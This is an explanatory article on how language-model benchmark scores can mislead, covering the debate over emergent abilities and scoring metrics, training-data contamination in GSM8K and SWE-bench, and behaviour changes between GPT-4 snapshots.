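A researcher could instead use the token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is approximately

expected number of errors ≈ L(1 − p)

The second formula is a straight line in p, and the first is a curve that stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. For an answer of 10 tokens, they give these values:

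| Probability p of getting each token right | Chance that all 10 are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Each increase of 0.15 in p removes 1.5 errors from the average answer. But the exact-match score rises by about 1 point when p goes from 0.50 to 0.65, 9 points from 0.65 to 0.80, and 49 points from 0.80 to 0.95.

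Small test sets make the curve look even more abrupt. A model with p = 0.50 should get about one question in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of getting none right, and a reader would conclude that it can't do the task. Having few model sizes adds to the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a plot cannot show what happens between those two sizes.

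Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single letter. The usual scoring rule, probability ranking, gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.49 adds nothing to the score, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 adds the full point. If the right option passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, would show both changes as small improvements.

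Tokens in a real answer aren't independent. For instance, a mistake in carrying can make the next digit of a sum wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

### Three tests of the reinterpretation

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models grew, but scoring the same answers by token edit distance showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model, whose accuracy had seemed close to zero, scored above chance on exact matching. The result from the larger test set is harder to dismiss because it keeps the original scoring rule. The evidence that improvement is gradual is weaker, because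 with only four models, a sudden change between the two largest sizes can't be ruled out.

For their second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench results using an emergence score, which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in results between neighbouring sizes. A family that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, and one that climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps would get 3. At most 5 of the 39 scoring rules in BIG-Bench produced possible jumps. In a list of cases that Wei had identified by hand, two rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92%.

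That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. A better comparison keeps the model's outputs fixed and changes the rule. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA on tasks where it had shown jumps under the multiple-choice rule, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They also warn that BIG-Bench offers many opportunities for a jump to occur by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes up to 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the total at roughly a million.

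For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff, such as 0.003, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting three in a row right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

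The paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's more cautious claim.

### When only a complete answer is useful

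Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One objection is that people often care about exact success. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. On such tasks, a model's usefulness does rise steeply, because it follows the exact-match score.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this. They write that the best scoring rule arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind. But the objection applies only to the jump in the score, and does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model or that the jump was unpredictable. Under the formula, a 90% success rate requires p to be about 0.99 for 10-token answers and about 0.999 for 100-token answers. A researcher who knows how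 p grows with size can estimate how large a model must be to reach either figure.

### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim that continuous scoring rules remove the jumps in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss, the cross-entropy loss on the general text that a model learns from, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores regardless of size.

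Scores on eight benchmarks improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval's Chinese exam questions, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token.

Du and colleagues then rescored the models on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement has nothing to do with answering questions. If the four options are right equally often, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that also ignores the question but gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better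 only because it spreads its guesses. A model must score below 0.75 to show that it can tell right options from wrong ones, and the models did not do so until their loss reached the threshold.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. Assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than random guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth curve would then mostly show improvement among models that still did no better than random guessing. The argument also weakens the cross-entropy evidence in Wei and colleagues' paper. A model can assign more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones, for example because it has learned what answers generally look like.

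This is a good reply to the claim that continuous scoring always removes the threshold, but the scores climb gradually, rather than jump, after the loss falls below 2.2. Du and colleagues applied the continuous rules to only two of the four benchmarks, and not to GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answers. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits it, so researchers can't apply it to other models.

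### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Scaling plots usually show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each size, differing only in their random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints about the position of each digit, and tested them on 40-digit sums.

At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer sums, others had not, and few were in between. The proportion of successes increased gradually with size, but this can look like a jump to a researcher who trains only one model of each size. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the proportion of successes rises with size from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score then rises fairly evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%,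 56% and 81.5%, but the researcher may well see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%.

On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores rose almost in a straight line as models grew and another whose scores jumped, although the training data and settings were the same. The same seed gives models of different sizes unrelated starting values, so each curve amounts to one random draw per size. A reported threshold may therefore reflect chance differences between training runs.

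The scoring method does not explain the two clusters, which remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in the answer. The researchers also found one abrupt change across the whole population. No model generalised to longer sums until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention component) in each layer. Beyond that point some models succeeded, though at first they were a minority. The smallest size at which a model can learn the task is thus well below the size at which most models do, and readers can easily confuse the two in a plot with one model per size.

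Training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the training material, the copies with half a billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or more. The loss on the correct answers also split into separate groups, so the multiple-choice rule did not cause the split in scores.

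A model that knows nothing about the subject should still score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. The group near 0% scored lower because its models had not learned to give a valid answer. The split was therefore mainly between models that had learned the multiple-choice format and models that had not. This supports the paper's statistical argument, but it would be misleading to describe the split as larger models suddenly gaining knowledge of law and history.

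### Sudden changes during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps within individual training runs. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model had to continue it.

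The probability of the correct next number stayed very small for much of the training and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. For most of the run, these versions were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Three other simple tasks showed similar patterns.

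They present this as evidence against the mirage explanation, because probability is a continuous measure. But a plot of probability can also hide progress. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss halves, yet both probabilities look like zero on the plot. An artificial task in the same paper provides stronger evidence, because the loss itself stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. The researchers trace the jumps in Pythia to the model learning where to direct its attention, which is a matter of how circuits form during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise accepts the criticism of thresholded scores but reports discontinuous changes in continuous measures taken inside the model.

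A model can learn individual skills suddenly even when scaling laws are smooth. If it learns thousands of small skills at different times, each may arrive abruptly while the average loss falls steadily. Baherwani and colleagues favour this explanation. Other researchers had proposed it earlier, and Schaeffer and colleagues had called it a very interesting hypothesis. But the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. They say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

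### The score, the ability and the prediction

The word "emergent" has been used for several claims, and some have held up better than others. The claim that scores jump as models grow is true for some tasks and model families under exact matching or the usual multiple-choice rule, so it survives as a behavioural regularity if the scoring rule is stated as part of it. The stronger claim that small models could not do the tasks at all has failed. For GPT-3's arithmetic, a larger test was enough to refute it.

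Another claim is that the underlying ability jumps. The arithmetic results support gradual improvement, while the MMLU results suggest a real threshold followed by a gradual climb. In small models, some simple skills seem to appear suddenly, but at a time and size that depend partly on chance. The claim therefore holds for particular skills, but not as a general description of what happens as models grow. Nobody has run the decisive experiment on the largest models, which is to train many copies that differ only in their seed. Small models may also have more capacity than their scores suggest. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Snell and others in which training on a specific task made the ability appear in smaller models.

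The remaining claim is that nobody could have predicted the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats this claim as the real target of the mirage argument, since a behaviour that looks unpredictable under one scoring rule may be predictable under another. The claim doesn't hold in every case. Where the exact-match formula applies, researchers can measure p in small models, extend its trend and calculate a larger model's score. But fitting a smooth curve to existing results is easier than forecasting new ones. If a score stays at chance until the loss reaches 2.2, researchers can't use the earlier scores to predict where the rise will start. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with their cross-entropy results, which improved early but couldn't be used to predict when the score would rise. And where success depends on the seed, even a good forecast can give only the probability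 that a particular model will succeed.

As of October 2026, the suddenness of these abilities was still contested (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that benchmark curves cannot settle the dispute, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense used in physics and biology. They would be most confident that an ability is emergent when researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that explains it and can change the behaviour by intervening on that mechanism. Behavioural findings are usually trusted more than mechanistic accounts, but this criterion uses a mechanistic account to test whether a behavioural jump is genuine. By the survey's count, Wei had catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and most of them have never been tested this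 way.

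## Test scores that depend on having seen the test

A score can also depend on the particular questions in a test if the model was trained on them. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which includes popular benchmarks, often with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, such as when a developer collects a page that quotes a question. Developers commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this misses paraphrased copies.

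A contaminated score is still reproducible, since anyone who repeats the test with the same items will get about the same number. Testing on a random sample of those items won't reveal the problem either, because the whole set was public. The score is wrong only as a measure of how well the model answers questions it hasn't seen, which is how people usually read it.

Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items, regardless of their difficulty, and solves a share q of the questions it hasn't seen. Then

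score on old items = m + (1 − m)q

score on new items = q

gap = m(1 − q)

If m is 0.2 and q is 0.7, the model scores 76% on the old items and 70% on new ones. If q is 0.95, it scores 96% and 95%, because a better model can gain less from having seen the test.

### A matched set of new questions

GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, has 1,319 test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement, GSM1k, which the company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check.

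The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to invent new ones without using language models. Each new problem had to take a given number of steps, and these step counts were assigned in the same proportions as in GSM8K. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped another 170 to match the sizes, leaving 1,205.

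Nineteen paid participants tested whether GSM1k problems could be told apart from GSM8K problems by looking for the odd one out in sets of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. They picked correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is within sampling error of the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GSM1k was therefore about as hard as GSM8K, and perhaps slightly easier. A check with models trained on older data is less informative, because the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

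### Which gaps are larger than chance

Even an uncontaminated model would score slightly differently on the two tests, because each is a limited sample of possible questions. If the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/1319 + 1/1205) ) ≈ 0.040 × √( p(1 − p) )

A gap is significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

| True accuracy | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
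|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |

Of the 63 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. That 8.0-point drop is about four standard errors. Mistral-7B's drop of 2.7 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

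Of the 63 models, 17 scored significantly lower on the new questions and two scored significantly higher. Chance alone should produce one or two in each direction. The human solvers' results make it unlikely that the new questions were unusually hard, which would have lowered all the models' scores together.

The gaps also depended on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different worked examples and a slightly different answer phrase, 12 models dropped significantly, only five of which were among the original 17. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium (the version for long inputs) went from losing 4.4 points to gaining 0.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from gaining 3.1 points to losing 6.4, while its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the scoring software couldn't read the format of its earlier answers. Counting significant results somewhat exaggerates the disagreement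 between prompts. Google's Gemma-7B, for example, was no longer on the list, although its gap only shrank from 4.3 points to 3.6. The researchers say that much the same families of models look overfitted under both prompts, but results from one prompt are not enough to show that a particular model is overfitted.

### Whether memorised questions explain the gaps

If models lose points because they had memorised GSM8K, the models with the largest gaps should find its text most predictable. To test this, Zhang and colleagues computed the average log-probability that each model gave to the GSM8K test questions, per character:

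(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters, which allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. Squaring the correlation gives 0.13, so predictability accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link much stronger, but the paper's other statistics fit the weaker reading.)

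Some models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral-7B with further training in mathematics, had one of the largest gaps although GSM8K's text was relatively unpredictable to it. Its developers had used artificial data to reward correct steps, and the researchers suspect that this leaked information about how to solve GSM8K problems without leaking the problems themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Contamination in the strict sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar questions, or by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

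The best models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations. Leading developers may have been more careful about their training data, or their models may have been good enough to solve the new questions whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second because they saw signs of overfitting in every Mistral model except Mistral Large, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model's training data. This evidence is weak, because among Mistral's own models only Mistral Medium had a significant gap, and only under the first prompt.

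The formula for the gap gives a better reason to doubt that these models had never seen the test. If GPT-4o solves 92.9% of new questions and had memorised 30% of GSM8K, its gap would be only 2.1 points, about the smallest that a comparison of this size can detect. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's score was accurate, but weak evidence about whether the model had seen the questions.

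### New names and numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes an easier way to get new questions. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions that required the same steps as the originals. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Models often subtracted those five from the total.

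The researchers tested 25 models, including these:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause of the drops, but their main hypothesis is that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

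The added clauses caused much larger drops than the new names and numbers, but they test something else, since a model that has never seen GSM8K could still be misled by a distracting detail. Not all the clauses are clearly irrelevant, either. In one problem, someone buys loaves and muffins and plans to donate a few of each, and the model has to work out how much more the loaves cost. The o1 models subtracted the donated items before comparing the costs, which some people might do too.

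### Objections to the GSM-Symbolic result

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that the variation between the 50 tests is unsurprising. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the variance of its number of correct answers is Np(1 − p). Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 74 of the 100 original questions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 new tests, which ranged from about 69% to 81%, fall inside that interval.

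Their objection to the drops is similar. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, which at 88% accuracy gives a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions.

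The new numbers may also have made the problems harder. In the one template the paper printed as an example, the original problem had 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in sums of different sizes, and estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower scores on this template by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

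Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models rarely make arithmetic mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's written answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But in a problem with four independent calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost.

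Treating the old and new scores as unrelated samples also wastes information, because each new question has an original that it can be compared with. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and made use of this pairing. They fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b × V

where aₜ is how easy template t is for the model, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. If b is negative, the model does worse on new versions than on originals of the same difficulty. To find the uncertainty in b, they redrew the templates at random 2,000 times and fitted the equation again each time.

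Only eight of the 20 models had a significant effect, before any correction for the number of models tested. The researchers also confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they added a term for number size, the effect stopped being significant in half of the remaining cases. They then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four other styles, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution. Five of the eight models no longer had a significant effect with any of these styles.

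A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, especially with only 100 templates. But the evidence does rule out the broad claim that models in general lose accuracy on new versions because they can't reason. A few small models probably lose accuracy, for reasons that may include arithmetic.

### Consistency on single problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue, without relying on the average, that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses. A model that solves the original should therefore solve every version in which only the names change, but Gemma2-9B got some of them wrong.

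The published figures support this for other models when numbers change as well. Each of the 50 tests contains one version of every template, so the variance of their totals estimates N times the wording component that Romanou and colleagues used. Dividing by Np(1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy, gives the equivalent of their wording share:

share = (standard deviation of the 50 totals)² / ( Np(1 − p) )

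GPT-4o-mini averaged 91.7 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2.02, so the share is about 54%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it is about 78%. These estimates are rough, but random choice of tokens can't explain them, because both models always took the most probable token. Whether these models solve a given problem thus depends heavily on its names and numbers, though some versions may have harder numbers.

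The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different claims. Ivanova and colleagues show that the drop in average scores could be due to chance, while Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that the models are inconsistent on individual problems. Neither finding establishes that models imitate reasoning instead of doing it, which is a claim about mechanism. A model that set up every problem correctly but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes would also be inconsistent.

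### Programming tests with faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The scoring software then runs tests the model hasn't seen, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

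In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests rejects a working fix if it doesn't name a function "get_annotation". In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

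Faults like these lower scores. If the 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. The true limit may be lower, since the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, which raises scores. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Each of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from the identification number alone. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added or report how often each model remembered a problem, so nobody can use the audit to correct the published scores.

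A test that requires an unstated detail favours a model that has seen the answer, so the two faults don't simply cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that the project had added such a parameter in about that version. A better programmer who had never seen the project's later code would probably have failed. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score.

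Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, from a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It had found contamination there less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In July 2026, after a second audit, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

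Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, but some tests were too lenient and accepted partial fixes, which raises scores even without contamination. The engineers considered leniency the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The scores show that a "broken" task can still be passed. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed the missing requirements or already known them, unless the engineers were too harsh.

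### What each case undermined

Some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and in some cases this changed their ranking. Math-Shepherd was slightly ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, at 82.6% to 81.7%. On GSM1k, it was behind by 5.2 points, and by 10.3 with the alternative prompt. But the results still supported the claim that these models could do school mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but still solved just over half of the new problems.

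Scores fell less on GSM-Symbolic than its headline claim suggests, at least for the better models. The paper's best-supported finding is that a model may solve one version of a problem and fail another. As with paraphrased questions, this disproves only the claim that the model solves such problems every time.

The SWE-bench audits cast the most doubt on comparisons between leading models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in the six months before the audit, or 30 problems, far fewer than the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. A lead or gain of that size could reflect better programming, better recall of solutions seen in training, or lucky guesses about unstated requirements.

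Larger improvements are harder to dismiss. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, those tasks would account for at most 34.1 of the 57 points. The other 23 points must come from tasks the engineers did not judge to be broken. Contamination could still explain part of that rise, and only testing models on tasks written after they finished training could show how much.

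## The same model name before and after an update

Companies often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so someone who repeats a test a few months later may be testing a different model. Some providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say will not change. They also offer undated model names, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest", which they can switch to a newer version at any time.

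### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) went viral because it seemed to show that GPT-4 was getting worse. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both models are now far out of date, but the researchers published every prompt and reply, so the case is still one of the easiest to check.

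| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Questions that require a Wikipedia search (7,405) | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
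| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |
| Programming problems (50) | Replies that run unedited and pass the tests | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Questions answered | 97.6% to 23.4% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Questions answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |

Each model improved on some tasks and got worse on others, and the two often changed in opposite directions. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

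Some of the largest changes were in format. On the programming problems, the June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly, and the testing software could not run the result. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, instead of falling by 42 points. With only 50 problems, that rise could still be chance. In the Wikipedia task, it was the March version that used the wrong format. It sometimes found the right answer, but the program that ran the searches couldn't read its reply.

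A separate test asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. GPT-4 followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of its answer.

The medical exam shows that a fairly stable average can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score fell by 4.5 percentage points, or about 15 questions, but its answer changed on 12.2% of the questions, or about 41. So the June version must have corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones, unless many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

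### The mix of primes and composites

The prime-number test drew the most attention. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The researchers asked whether numbers such as 17077 were prime, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June, its replies averaged 4 characters, the length of "[No]".

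Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. For the June version it made almost no difference: accuracy was 51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it. GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction. In March it tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards, sometimes concluding that the number was prime after all. The June version reasoned first, and asking for steps raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 76.2%.

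Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime and half were composite. Chen and colleagues published a confusion matrix for each version, which shows how often each kind of number received each answer. Dividing their figures by each kind's share of the numbers gives the following rates.

| Version | Primes called prime | Composites called composite | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
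| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It was therefore right about nearly every composite and wrong about nearly every prime, and its overall accuracy depended almost entirely on how many primes the test contained. If a share π of the numbers are prime, then

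accuracy = π × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − π) × (accuracy on composites)

For GPT-4 this gives 70.4 + 27.2π in March and 99.8 − 97.4π in June, in percent.

| Share of primes in the test | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| 23.6% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 0 |
| 11% | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 points |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 points |

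The first version of the study tested only primes, which is why Popular Science's *ChatGPT’s accuracy has gotten worse, study shows* could report that GPT-4 had identified them with nearly 98% accuracy in March. About 11% of the whole numbers in the study's range, 1,000 to 20,000, are prime. If the researchers had drawn numbers at random from that range, the headline would have been that GPT-4 had improved by 16 points. That would have been misleading too, because a program that always answers "composite" would score 89% on such a test.

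One measure that doesn't depend on the mix of primes and composites is the percentage of primes the model calls prime minus the percentage of composites it calls prime. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to whether the number is prime. Between March and June, it fell from 68 to 2 for GPT-4 and rose from about −1 to 57 for GPT-3.5. On these numbers and with this prompt, GPT-4's answers did become much less informative.

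### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University soon criticised the first version of the study in detail in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which can change how it responds to a particular prompt without removing its capabilities. They argued that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of a loss of capability.

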